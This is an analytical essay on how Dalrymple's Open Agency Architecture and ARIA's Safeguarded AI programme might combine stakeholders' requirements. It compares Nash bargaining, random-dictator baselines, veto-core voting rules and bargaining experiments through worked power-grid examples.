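In Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, many groups would help build the world model and write down their requirements, and an AI would search for a policy that met them. In August 2023, Dalrymple proposed using Nash bargaining to combine the requirements. He also chose an unusual disagreement point, which affects the result at least as much as the choice of Nash's rule does.

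### From a bargaining solver to Nash's rule

The outline davidad published in December 2022 already included a bargaining solver. It also mentioned a "founding coalition" that might let the AI's top-level policy run for some number of decades, so a single bargain could bind everyone for that long. The coalition would weigh the harm of locking in one policy against the time researchers need to solve a more ambitious form of alignment.

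Kolly and Segerie describe the steps leading up to the bargain in an explanation that Dalrymple proofread in April 2023. Language models help each stakeholder express its wishes in the formal language of the world model. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding good results, then produces several policies. The designers calculate each stakeholder's expected utility under every policy, and the solver decides which policy to adopt. Kolly and Segerie don't say which bargaining rule the solver uses. The top-level policy might run for a week, for example, before people can replace it. A weekly bargain is easier to correct than one that lasts for decades, but parties who bargain week by week miss trades in which one side gives something up this week in return for a gain in a later week.

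The solver can choose only among policies that training has found. Suppose the grid's engineers train one policy to maximise the plain sum of the two gains, and another to maximise a sum in which one river point counts as much as five hospital points. This training finds P and R but misses Q. With gains measured from the no-AI baseline, the Nash solution is an even coin toss between P and R, with expected gains of (5, 2.5).

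The engineers can use the test for proportional fairness to decide what to train next. They weight each party by one divided by its current gain, so a river point counts for two hospital points. Q scores 13 on this weighted sum, while P and R score 10 each, so training finds Q and Nash's rule selects it. The weights then change, and at Q a river point counts for about 1.7 hospital points. No policy beats Q on the new sum, so the search ends. A practical solver would alternate between training and bargaining in this way.

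*A list of core AI safety problems* (August 2023) specified the bargaining rule under fairness, the last of its thirteen problems. Dalrymple writes that anyone who proposes to change the world with AI has an ethical obligation to come as close as possible to a fair *Pareto improvement* for all citizens, meaning a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. He proposes accepting different models and specifications from all stakeholders and looking for a Nash solution "with respect to the random dictator policy". The disagreement point is then what the parties would get on average if one of them, drawn at random, chose for everyone. In the comments, he gave the whole architecture about a 30% chance of working in time.

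### Reasons for choosing Nash

Dalrymple's stated reason for using the Nash bargaining solution is that it "balances fairness and Pareto-optimality". He also says fairness matters in practice because engineers and governments need to feel good about the project and work together without hiding their goals. In an annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, he adds that decision-makers will join a coalition more readily if its AI will leave everyone better off than the status quo.

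All of this supports a compromise from which every party gains, but none of it favours Nash's rule over the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Other features of the design make a somewhat better case for Nash's rule. Stakeholders write specifications in their own units, and with a scale-invariant rule they don't have to agree on an exchange rate. Both rules are scale-invariant, but Nash's rule also remains consistent when some parties settle and leave. It fits well with training, because each step of the search uses an ordinary weighted sum.

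Dalrymple also wants to accept a different world model from each stakeholder. Harsanyi's argument for summing utilities then doesn't apply, because it assumes shared beliefs. Nash's rule still works because it requires only each party's estimate of its own gain.

But the result may be a bad bargain. For example, P and R might have the same effects in every kind of summer, while the hospital operator's model assigns 80% probability to a cool summer and the river authority's model assigns 80% to a hot one. Under a plan that runs P if the summer is cool and R if it is hot, the hospital operator expects 8 points and the river authority expects 4, each by its own model, so both prefer this plan to Q. If the two kinds of summer are equally likely, the plan's expected scores are only (5, 2.5), and both would have been better off with Q.

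The architecture's worst-case scoring prevents this. With both parties' models in the set, the plan scores only (2, 1), and Q wins easily. So the parties can contribute different models, but the solver should check every party's gain against all of them.

### Starting from a random dictator

On the grid, a random dictator gives (5, 2.5), so Nash's rule now maximises $(g_A - 5)(g_B - 2.5)$. Between Q and P this is

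$$(g_A - 5)\left(\tfrac{7}{8}(10 - g_A) - \tfrac{5}{2}\right),$$

which peaks at $g_A \approx 6.07$. The AI runs P about one time in 56 and Q otherwise.

For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the ideal point also changes. The hospital can get at most 7.14 points without pushing the river authority below 2.5, and the river authority can get at most 3.75 without pushing the hospital below 5. The rule moves both parties 60% of the way from the baseline to these limits. The egalitarian rule adds one point to each party's baseline, which selects exactly Q.

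| Rule | Gains of A and B, starting from no AI | Gains of A and B, starting from a random dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3.5) | (6.07, 3.44) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.36, 3.18) | (6.29, 3.25) |
| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | (6, 3.5) |

The choice among these rules changes the hospital's gain by up to 2.36 points when the baseline is no AI, but by only 0.29 points when it is a random dictator. The random-dictator baseline is close to the frontier, so it leaves little to divide. This could help parties who can't agree on a rule, since none of them loses much by giving way. But they would first have to agree on the baseline, which now affects what each party gets more than the rule does.

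The new baseline also weakens Nash's rule in some ways. For example, the rule no longer resists decoys. If the river authority certifies its extreme policy at (0, 7), which it would choose as dictator, the baseline rises to (5, 3.5) and the Nash solution moves to (5.5, 3.79), so the authority gains from the decoy.

The baseline can also reward a party for being ungenerous. If policy W, at (10, 3), becomes available and the hospital would choose it as dictator, the baseline is (5, 4). That point is already on the frontier, so there is nothing left to bargain over and the hospital falls from 6.07 points to 5. But P is just as good for the hospital as W, though it does nothing for the river. If the hospital says it would choose P, the baseline stays at (5, 2.5) and Nash's rule gives (8.75, 3.25), which is 3.75 points more for the hospital than if it says W.

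When bargaining starts from a random dictator, a large group benefits both from its greater weight in Nash's rule and from its higher chance of containing the dictator. With nine hospitals and one river authority, a random dictator gives each hospital 9 points on average and the river authority half a point. Nash's rule then gives the river authority 0.54 points, compared with 0.875 when the parties start from no AI. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, which otherwise ignore the number of hospitals, give it about 0.7.

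A random dictator is an attractive baseline partly because designers can calculate it from the parties' specifications and the available policies. They don't have to predict the world without the AI, a prediction each party has a reason to distort. It also gives each party an equal chance of choosing the policy. But on the grid, Nash's rule gives both parties more than a random dictator would even when its baseline is the world without the AI, so it doesn't need the random-dictator baseline to protect them.

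### Fanatics and the empty set

In a comment on *A list of core AI safety problems*, Thomas Cederborg objected that a random dictator gives too much power to people who want to hurt others. A milder version can arise on the grid with the reckless policy that gives the hospital 12 points and takes 5 from the river authority. If the hospital were dictator, it would choose this policy, so the baseline becomes (6, 0) and the Nash solution moves to (8, 1.75). The river authority therefore loses about half its gain, even though the AI will never run the reckless policy.

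Cederborg's example is about fanatics who believe heretics deserve eternal torture, and who count everyone else as a heretic. A powerful AI would be very good at hurting people, so even a tiny chance that a fanatic becomes dictator can dominate the baseline. Suppose one person in a million is such a fanatic. For everyone else, having no AI is worth 0, a good outcome is worth 10, and torture by an AI is worth −100 million. A random dictator then gives each of them about −90 on average, and under Nash's rule an agreement worth −50 counts as a gain of 40. People might accept a terrible agreement because it is the only way to stop the fanatics from asking for something worse.

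Cederborg had raised the same objection to Parliamentarian CEV, a proposal in which delegates negotiate over what people would want after ideal reflection. It also uses a random dictator as its baseline.

Dalrymple replied that he meant a narrower rule, under which the dictator may choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with "no superintelligence". Torturing heretics makes them worse off than in that world, so no dictator can choose it. The grid's reckless policy is excluded for the same reason, and the baseline returns to (5, 2.5).

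This answers the objection, but the designers can no longer avoid predicting the world without the AI. They need that prediction for every party before they can work out what a dictator may choose.

Cederborg then argued that there may be no Pareto improvements. He imagines two people, Gregg and Jeff, who would each rather have no AI than one that lets heretics go unpunished, whatever it offers them. They disagree about who the heretics are, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them, so any policy that improves someone's life is unacceptable to Gregg or Jeff. Two such people in a population of billions are enough to leave the dictator with nothing to choose from, and the only permitted outcome is then a world without the AI.

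Much depends on whether people like Gregg and Jeff have a price. Suppose the AI gives them material benefits $f_1$ and $f_2$, and each subtracts $k$ times the other's benefit from his own:

$$u_1 = f_1 - k f_2, \qquad u_2 = f_2 - k f_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_1 + u_2 = (1-k)(f_1 + f_2).$$

If $k$ is below 1, the AI can make both people better off by giving them equal benefits. If $k$ is exactly 1, their utilities always add up to zero, so no Pareto improvement exists. If $k$ is above 1, the only Pareto improvements make both materially worse off, because each enjoys the other's loss more than they mind their own.

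People with strongly opposed beliefs already trade with each other, which suggests that most have a $k$ well below 1. But if even one person loses a point whenever any of nine neighbours gains one, the AI can make a Pareto improvement only by giving that person at least nine points for every point it gives each neighbour, which rewards hostility.

Another response is to have the AI do less. Gregg may object to an unethical AI that decides the fate of the world but tolerate one that balances a power grid. Dalrymple's list is similarly modest, since it includes only preventing catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. A committed Gregg would still refuse, because preventing a catastrophe would also save people Gregg considers heretics.

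Some people also expect such views to disappear on reflection. That might help a proposal like Parliamentarian CEV, but the Open Agency Architecture uses the requirements that stakeholders actually write.

The designers could leave Gregg and Jeff out, but Cederborg warns that bargaining among only some of the people affected can be dangerous for the rest. Suppose only Bob and Dave bargain on behalf of ten people, whose lives are each worth 10 without the AI. Bob wants to punish the five he considers heretics, and Dave cares only about the average. Bob accepts a policy that lowers the heretics to −70 and raises the other five to 100, and Dave accepts it too because the average rises to 15. The heretics need either to take part in the bargaining or to be protected by a limit on harm that no agreement can override.

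Cederborg's remedy is to give each person influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. Dave could then object to Gregg's wish to punish him. The AI could still take account of people's concern for others, since most people would welcome a stranger's wish to keep them safe. Cederborg admits that the idea is underspecified and says it is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

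I think his objection refutes the claim that a powerful AI could be a Pareto improvement for every citizen by their own standards. It matters much less when a hospital operator and a river authority bargain over a grid.

### A baseline built from smaller groups

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has looked for a baseline that a few extreme people can't exploit. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British government body behind Safeguarded AI, has funded her work. One standard baseline gives each person the most they could secure if everyone else tried to hurt them, which means starting from a world in which all of humanity does its worst to each person. A world with no people also fails as a baseline, because a single person who prefers that world can block every alternative.

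Kosoy instead builds the baseline from smaller groups. A group of one gets that person's favourite outcome. For a larger group, we remove each member in turn and find the solution for those who remain. Each person's baseline is the worst payoff they get in any of these solutions, and we then apply Nash's rule using these baselines.

On the grid, the solution is P without the river authority and R without the hospital. The baseline is therefore (0, 0), and Nash's rule picks Q. Now add the resident who loses 100 points if any AI runs the grid. Without the resident, the other two choose Q, so the resident's baseline is −100. The hospital and the river authority each still have a baseline of 0. If the AI runs Q with probability $p$ and stays off otherwise, the product of the gains is

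$$6p \times 3.5p \times 100(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p = 2/3$. The resident makes the AI less likely to run but can't veto it.

In Kosoy's example, $n$ people each want to exist, and one more person wants nobody to exist. Each of the $n$ people then exists with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is about 99.9% for a thousand people.

This handles extreme preferences better than a random dictator does, but it sacrifices unanimous consent. The resident ends up 67 points worse off on average than without the AI. In one variant, the solution for a smaller group can include deliberate harm to the person left out, whose baseline may then be worse than death. The calculation also has to cover every subgroup, and there are 1,023 subgroups for ten parties and more than a billion for thirty.

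### Who gets to bargain

Kolly and Segerie list the proposal's "political bargain" among their main criticisms of the architecture. Somebody has to decide whether the stakeholders are countries, religions, companies or generations, and whether people who don't exist yet count. Somebody also has to decide who represents each stakeholder, how much weight each gets, and how to measure its gains and losses. Kolly and Segerie hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that adversarial testing would help remove harmful requirements, but they are unsure how robust this would be.

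Dalrymple concedes part of this in the annex, where he writes that adopting the architecture isn't enough and that its supporters also have to say who should have high bargaining power, such as citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. But his fairness standard in the August list covers all citizens, while the bargaining solution takes specifications from stakeholders. If a government negotiates for its citizens, the bargain can leave the government better off and many of its citizens worse off.

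The same standard calls for improvements both in people's own judgment and from "a depersonalized well-being perspective". Nash's rule addresses only the first, because it doesn't compare one person's gains with another's.

Powerful parties also need a reason to join. Dalrymple argues that they will prefer a coalition to a race if they believe that even the winner of a race faces a real chance of catastrophe. Suppose two governments could share benefits worth 100, and each believes it has a 60% chance of winning a race for all of them. Each will demand at least 60, so no agreement is possible. If both also believe that the winner has a 20% chance of destroying everything, including its own prize, the race is worth only 48 to each. Their minimum demands then total 96, so an agreement is possible. In this example, evidence about the danger matters more for reaching agreement than the choice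 between Nash's rule and its alternatives.

### What became of the proposal

In 2024 the architecture became the basis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and Dalrymple stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name. In Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, requirements would be combined in the "sociotechnical gate", the part of the programme that would develop ways for stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks, suggest bargaining solutions, and decide whether to deploy a system. The thesis didn't specify which bargaining solution to use. It mentioned a "cooperative Nash equilibrium" among AI developers, but this is different from the Nash bargaining solution. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

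The gate would also check that expected benefits exceed expected risks. Like the utilitarian rule, this test can approve a policy that leaves one party worse off, so it cannot replace a bargain that protects everyone.

In its October 2024 call for proposals, ARIA treated the choice of rule as an open problem, asking which social choice mechanisms or bargaining solutions could best handle "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. One suggested project was to combine requirements about which states to reach and which to avoid into a single score for each possible course of events. Another was to explore the Pareto frontier with reinforcement learning and find the bargaining solution in a reasonable number of steps, as in the search that found Q. ARIA offered £3.4 million in total to fund two to six teams for up to 18 months, and the call also covered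 legal and institutional questions.

ARIA funded six teams. Markus Brill's project at the University of Warwick, "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems", is the closest to the bargaining problem. Another, led by Aviv Ovadya at the AI & Democracy Foundation, is about writing specifications through public deliberation. The other four cover AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI developers, and ways to verify safety without revealing private information. ARIA's funding also supported a study of how a society might decide which policies to accept.

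The programme has since moved away from the applications that would have needed a bargaining rule most. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning because AI had advanced faster than he expected, and many of the abilities he had planned to fund seemed likely to arrive anyway. ARIA instead put more effort into general tools for modelling and verification. It later dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity, where it is now backing eight projects with £22 million. Its current open call is also for cybersecurity.

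Ammann, who now directs the programme while Dalrymple advises it, also gives a political reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The architecture's bargain was meant to help bring about such an agreement. Bargaining solutions are still among the programme's interests, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

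The parties have less to bargain over in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use. The hospital operator and the river authority both want to keep attackers out of the grid, so one specification can serve them. Their interests conflict once an AI decides how hard to run the power stations.

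The programme's published project descriptions and 2026 thesis don't describe any system that has applied Nash's rule, or any other bargaining rule, to specifications from real stakeholders. An earlier plan for a prototype, *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, mostly proposed work on modelling and on deciding what to model first. An ARIA-funded project on pharmaceutical supply chains may be the most promising place for a trial. Its team has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals could each write a requirement for such a model, and the team could then compare the results of each rule with no AI as the disagreement point and with a random dictator as the disagreement point.

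## Deciding which policies society accepts

A society can start by ruling out the policies it finds unacceptable, then leave the choice among the rest to officials, engineers or a bargaining rule. This is easier than deciding which policy to run. Legislators and medical review boards already work this way when they decide what people may do. The approach also suits designs in which the verifier checks an AI against a set of permitted policies.

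*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), funded by ARIA, studies this task. In its model, each person reports a utility for every option and a threshold, and accepts the options whose utility is at or above that threshold. A rule then combines these reports and can return any number of options, from none to all. The paper's main rules use the utilities only to rank options, so people don't have to agree on a common unit. Parties without a cardinal utility, such as those with strict priorities, can therefore take part.

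### Three reasons to reject an option

Dong and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

Under an approval threshold, society accepts an option exactly when at least a fixed share of people, such as half, find it acceptable. Dong and colleagues prove that only rules of this kind judge each option independently of the others, treat all people alike, treat two options alike when each person values them equally, and never reject an option because one more person accepts it. The weakness of a threshold is that it ignores how strongly people object and why. If 45% of people reject a policy, the result is the same whether they all rank it near the bottom or mildly dislike it for unrelated reasons.

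Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs to find clearly better ones. Option X scores a point for each person who accepts X but not Y, and for each person who rejects both but prefers X. X beats or ties Y if it scores at least as many points as Y. Their rule keeps the options that can reach every other option through a chain of wins and ties. If everyone accepts at least one option in common, the rule keeps only the options that everyone accepts.

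### How much a minority can block

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that a group containing some share of the people should be able to block the same share of the options. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) lists applications of this idea to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel. The *Disapproval Veto Core* adds the acceptability thresholds. A group of $s$ people out of $n$ blocks an option if

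- every member prefers more than a share $1 - s/n$ of all options to it, and these are the same options for every member
- no member finds it acceptable.

Suppose ten people consider ten options, and three of them rank the options the same way and accept nothing near the bottom. The three can block an option only if they all consider more than 70% of the options better, which means at least eight of the ten. They can therefore block their two worst options but not their third-worst, since only seven options are better than it. If the three disagreed about which options were better, they might not be able to block anything.

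For each rejected option, officials can name a group that vetoed it and the options that group preferred. If the list of options is finite, a computer can find such a group in polynomial time.

But the Disapproval Veto Core can include options that hardly anyone supports. Suppose there are ten people and eleven options. Each person ranks a different option last, and they all rank the same option, D, second to last. Each person accepts the other nine options. Because there are more options than people, a single person can block their last choice. All ten options other than D are therefore rejected, though nine people accept each of them, and the only option left is D, which nobody accepts.

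The *Approval-Weighted Veto Core* avoids this by dividing the group's size, $s$, by the number of people who accept the option, $a$, instead of by the whole population, $n$. It also rejects any option that nobody accepts. In the example with D, it rejects all eleven options. In the earlier example, if the other seven people accept an option, the three can block it when more than $1 - 3/7$, or about 57%, of the options are better, which means they can block their bottom four. If only five people accept an option, the three can also block it when it is fifth from the bottom.

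Under this rule, at least half the people approve of every accepted option, and very small groups gain almost no extra power. A group of 10 in 1,000 can block about 1.01% of the options instead of 1%. Doubling everyone's veto power would also require the approval of half the people, but it would let the group of 10 block 2%. Doubling can also cause a rejected option to be accepted when one more opponent joins the population, because the newcomer reduces the blocking group's share of the population.

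Neither version protects people who consider every policy equally bad. Suppose 40% of people want no AI on the grid and dislike P, Q and R equally, while everyone else accepts Q. If the options are P, Q, R and no AI, the opponents prefer only one of the four to Q, so they can't block it. Under Nash's rule, a single resident with these views could keep the AI switched off. The veto cores prevent this, but they don't guarantee that each person does at least as well as without the AI.

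### The hospital and the river authority again

Suppose the options are all lotteries over P, Q and R, with every combination of probabilities counting equally. If the hospital accepts any probability of at least 0.90 and the river authority accepts any probability of at least 0.925, both veto cores contain exactly the lotteries that both parties accept. These include the 50/50 lottery between P and R, which has gains of (5, 2.5), even though both parties prefer Q.

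Someone still has to choose from this set. Nash's rule still picks Q, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (6.36, 3.18) to (6.25, 3.28). This gives designers who want to reject policies before bargaining a reason to prefer Nash's rule.

If both parties insist on 0.95, no lottery satisfies both. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, each party can block the half of the lotteries it likes least, which rules out gains below 5.48 for the hospital and below 2.96 for the river authority. Together they can also block any lottery if another is better for both. This leaves the part of the frontier from (5.48, 3.63) through Q to (6.62, 2.96). It contains the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions but not the egalitarian one, and neither party finds any lottery in it acceptable.

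The Approval-Weighted Veto Core accepts no policy in this case, so the grid runs without the AI, although Q would be better for both parties. With only two parties, each can veto any policy it claims to reject. A hospital that would settle for 0.90 could insist on 0.95 to force concessions, and then no policy might be accepted. Dong and colleagues assume honest reporting and leave incentives for future work.

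### Violations in five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on data from five sources. The table gives the number of elections in which each rule accepted at least one option of the kind described.

| Data | Elections | Disapproval Veto Core accepts an option that most people reject | Majority threshold accepts an option that a minority can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI answers to an ethical prompt, ranked by annotators | 319 | 52 | 50 |
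| Simulated elections with 50 voters and five options | 600 | 347 | 115 |
| Surveys on real political elections | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 hypothetical kidney recipients, judged using 301 people's priorities | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| 100 policies for self-driving cars, judged using data from 137 countries | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core had no violations of either kind, as its definition guarantees. However, it accepted disputed options in 132 of the 175 elections on AI answers that had a unanimously accepted option, and in all 60 on self-driving cars. Adding the pairwise comparison removed these violations but made the rule much more selective. In simulations with 50 options, the combined rule accepted about 3.5% of them, compared with 27% to 30% for the Approval-Weighted Veto Core alone.

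The defect in doubled veto power was also common. In 56 of the 60 kidney elections, the rule accepted an option it would have rejected if some of that option's opponents had not voted.

These results show that the failures also occur outside contrived examples, but the rates would probably be different for certified policies. The kidney recipients and driving policies were randomly generated, so they may include many more unattractive options than a verifier's list would. In the political surveys, many voters ranked only their favourites, which gives little information about what a minority most wants to avoid. With only four AI answers to choose from, a group must include more than a quarter of the annotators to block even its least favourite answer.

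### Ranking a policy among all possible policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting rules to the choice of a single policy. It describes each policy by how often the AI takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. A party's average reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so a flat cut through any policy's point separates the policies the party likes more than that policy from those it likes less.

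A policy's percentile for a party is the share of the solid's volume on the side of the cut that the party likes less. If the party doubles its unit, the cut doesn't move, so the percentile stays the same. Arrow's theorem still applies, and the method avoids comparing units between parties by letting all the other policies affect how any two policies rank.

Voting rules can use percentiles in place of ranks. The Borda rule adds up each policy's percentiles across the parties, and an approval rule counts the parties for whom a policy is above, say, the 90th percentile. The algorithm for finding a policy in the proportional veto core lets each party in turn remove roughly $1/n$ of the policy space by volume, starting with the policies it likes least. The *max-quantile* rule makes the lowest percentile across the parties as high as possible. On the grid, it chooses a lottery that runs P about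 5% of the time and Q otherwise, for gains of (6.19, 3.34). Each party prefers this lottery to about 64% of all lotteries over the three policies.

However many parties there are, some policy is at least as good for each of them as about 37% of all policies. The centre of gravity of the solid of policies is one, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least a fraction $1/e$ of the volume on each side. This percentage can't be compared directly with Nash's guarantee of $1/n$ of each party's largest gain, because a party can prefer a policy to most others and still gain little from it. Suppose 100 parties each want a different one of 100 actions. Taking each action 1% of the time gives every party only 1% of its largest gain, yet each party prefers this policy to 63% of all policies.

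Alamdari and colleagues simulated an inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents. In one version, each of five parties cared about a different warehouse, and their rewards had random scales that could differ by a factor of 20. The Gini index, which is 0 when all parties do equally well, was 0.44 under the utilitarian rule and 0.29 under the egalitarian rule, but only 0.02 under the max-quantile and Borda rules. The random scales put the utilitarian and egalitarian rules at a disadvantage because both compare raw rewards across parties. A better test would have included Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which ignore scale as the max-quantile and Borda rules do.

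Ignoring strength of preference also has a drawback. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) notes that the strong protection of the proportional veto core can greatly reduce overall welfare in the worst case, and proposes a family of rules that offer less protection but better worst-case welfare.

### Who writes the list

Rules that count options can give different results when someone adds copies of an option. In the example with ten people, suppose someone adds ten copies of the option the united three like least. The three now prefer only nine of the twenty options to it, so they can't block any of its eleven versions. On the grid, if the verifier certifies P twice under different names, the max-quantile outcome moves from (6.19, 3.34) to (7.23, 2.42). Copies don't affect bargaining solutions, because they don't change the feasible set.

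*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fixing a probability distribution over options and weighting each option by its probability. The paper looks for statements that a divided group can share, using a language model to write the candidates. If the model writes a neutral statement 99% of the time and insults a minority otherwise, the insults carry only 1% of the weight, so even a small minority can block them. The people involved have to find the distribution itself broadly acceptable. One distribution the paper considers gives more weight to options with higher total utility, but this requires comparing utility between people again.

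The method also works with a sample of options drawn from the distribution. It repeatedly picks a random person and removes that person's least favourite remaining option until one is left. The sample size needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. By the paper's formula, about 10,800 options are enough for 95% confidence if every group's veto share is reduced by ten percentage points, which leaves groups of less than 10% with no guarantee. Software could rank the options if people had written formal requirements.

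Much smaller samples worked well in simulations. Chooi and colleagues used a language model to simulate 100 people ranking 100 statements on each of six political topics, then gave the voting rules only 20 people and 20 statements. The statements chosen by a veto rule would have escaped being blocked if groups' veto shares were reduced by an average of less than 0.2 percentage points. On every topic, choosing the statement ranked first most often did worse than picking one at random.

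For certified policies, designers could measure shares of the volume of the feasible set of gains instead of shares of the listed policies or lotteries. Copies of a policy would then have no effect. Changing the unit for a party's gains would not affect the shares either, because it would scale every volume by the same factor. Decoys could still shift the result, so designers would also need a rule about whose policies the verifier examines.

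## What people accept as fair in experiments

The rules discussed so far all rest on axioms about what reasonable parties would agree to, and experiments have tested some of these axioms. The results bear on three separate questions: what bargainers settle on, what outsiders call fair, and what people would accept as binding. A bargainer who settles because time is running out, for example, may still think the result unfair and later refuse to honour it.

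### What bargainers settle on

In *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974), Nydegger and Owen had 30 pairs of male American undergraduates bargain face to face over about a dollar. Each pair did one of three tasks. The table gives the two players' payoffs in cents. The rules' predictions treat money as utility.

| Task | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | All ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide $1 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
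| Divide $1, with at most 60 cents for the first player | 50 and 50 | 37.5 and 62.5 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Divide 60 chips, worth 2 cents each to the first player and 1 cent to the second | 60 and 30 | 60 and 30 | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |

In the second task, capping one player's share made no difference, which supports Nash's independence axiom over the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The third task contradicts scale invariance, which both rules satisfy. The egalitarian rule fits all 30 pairs if gains are measured in cents. But two strangers at a table may find it awkward to ask for more than half, and a player's utility may not rise in proportion to money.

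Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, dealt with both problems. Their players typed messages to anonymous opponents and divided lottery tickets instead of money. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise won nothing. The payoffs were probabilities, like those of a party whose requirement either holds or fails. In one game both prizes were $1, and in another one player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. Nash's theory predicts an equal split of the tickets in both games, because a larger prize only changes the unit of a player's utility.

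When each player knew only their own prize, the two split the tickets almost equally. When both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got about 35 percentage points more of the tickets on average, short of the 50-point gap that would have equalised their expected winnings. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports that these averages come from only 8 and 11 pairs, and adds a larger experiment with 46 pairs.

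The players in the larger experiment divided chips. When one player's chips were worth three times as much as the other's and both knew it, 37 of the 41 Pareto-optimal agreements lay between equal chips and equal money. When players knew only what their own chips were worth, they split the chips almost equally, even in games where the first player had to give up two chips for each one the second gained. Nash's rule would have given the first player twice as many chips as the second in those games. So these bargainers tended to equalise a quantity that both could see.

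That tendency to equalise gains can be perverse when the stakes differ, because it gives fewer tickets to the player with more to win. Suppose the neighbours and the customer of the chemical plant from earlier agree that a fatal release is as bad as 10,000 late shipments. If they equalise their gains, the neighbours get only about 7% of the possible safety improvement, which leaves a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,070. If they thought a release was only 778 times as bad as a late shipment, the neighbours would get half of the improvement. The worse they consider a death, the less protection the neighbours get. People who live next to a chemical plant have reason to think that their higher stakes give them a stronger claim, whereas students dividing lottery tickets had no reason to think this about a larger prize.

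Most of the students accepted inequality when equality would have helped nobody. In another of Roth and Malouf's lottery games, one player could have up to a 60% chance of winning and the other up to 30%, and neither player's chance reduced the other's. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60% and 30%, and one chose 30% each. This favours the lexicographic version of the egalitarian rule over the plain one, which would limit the first player to 30%.

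*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports a broader test with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Anonymous pairs had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs earned them real money, and could chat and make offers freely. Over 12 rounds, the experimenters varied how many eggs each player's hens laid, the tax on each player's eggs, and how many hens each player kept if they reached no agreement.

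Pairs reached agreement 86% of the time, and 99% of those agreements distributed every hen. Taxes that affected only outcomes the players would not have chosen anyway made little difference, as Nash's independence axiom requires. Taxes that ruled out the usual outcome lowered the taxed player's earnings, as monotonicity requires. Scale invariance failed again, because players whose hens laid more eggs got fewer hens.

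The next table compares all the agreements with five rules. *Deal-me-out* gives both players equal final payoffs unless one of them would do better without an agreement. That player then gets the disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the rules often give the same split.

| Rule | Agreements that match it exactly | Average distance from the agreements |
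|---|---|---|
| Equal final payoffs | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Egalitarian (equal gains) | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

Equal final payoffs were the most common result, but other agreements were often far from equal, so deal-me-out came closest to the actual agreements on average. On the grid, final payoffs are equal at the maximin outcome, (7.33, 2.33), not at the egalitarian one, (4, 4).

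The disagreement point mattered less than the theory predicts. Under Nash's rule, ten extra hens for a player if there is no agreement should bring that player five more hens in the agreement. In most rounds they brought one or fewer, but about three in the most unequal rounds.

Some players even accepted less than their disagreement payoff, the amount they would have received without an agreement. In five of the rounds, an equal division left one player below that amount. Equal divisions still made up about 32% of agreements when that player lost 17% of the disagreement payoff by dividing equally. They made up 19% when the loss was 44%, and no pair divided equally when it was 62%. The sums were small, though, and in Paris a 44% loss was 80 cents. A hospital operator is unlikely to accept more outages than it would have without the AI just to be level with a river authority, so these results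 are a poor reason to drop the disagreement point as a minimum.

### What outsiders call fair

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) gave division problems to people who had nothing to gain from the answer. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University, who were given one problem at the end of their entrance exam and had five minutes to choose from a list of answers.

In one problem, 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados must be divided between Jones and Smith. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Both care only about the vitamin. Of 163 respondents, 82% gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith the rest, so that each gets 800 milligrams. Only 2% gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which is the division that Nash's rule and the utilitarian rule both select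 if the disagreement point is no fruit for anyone.

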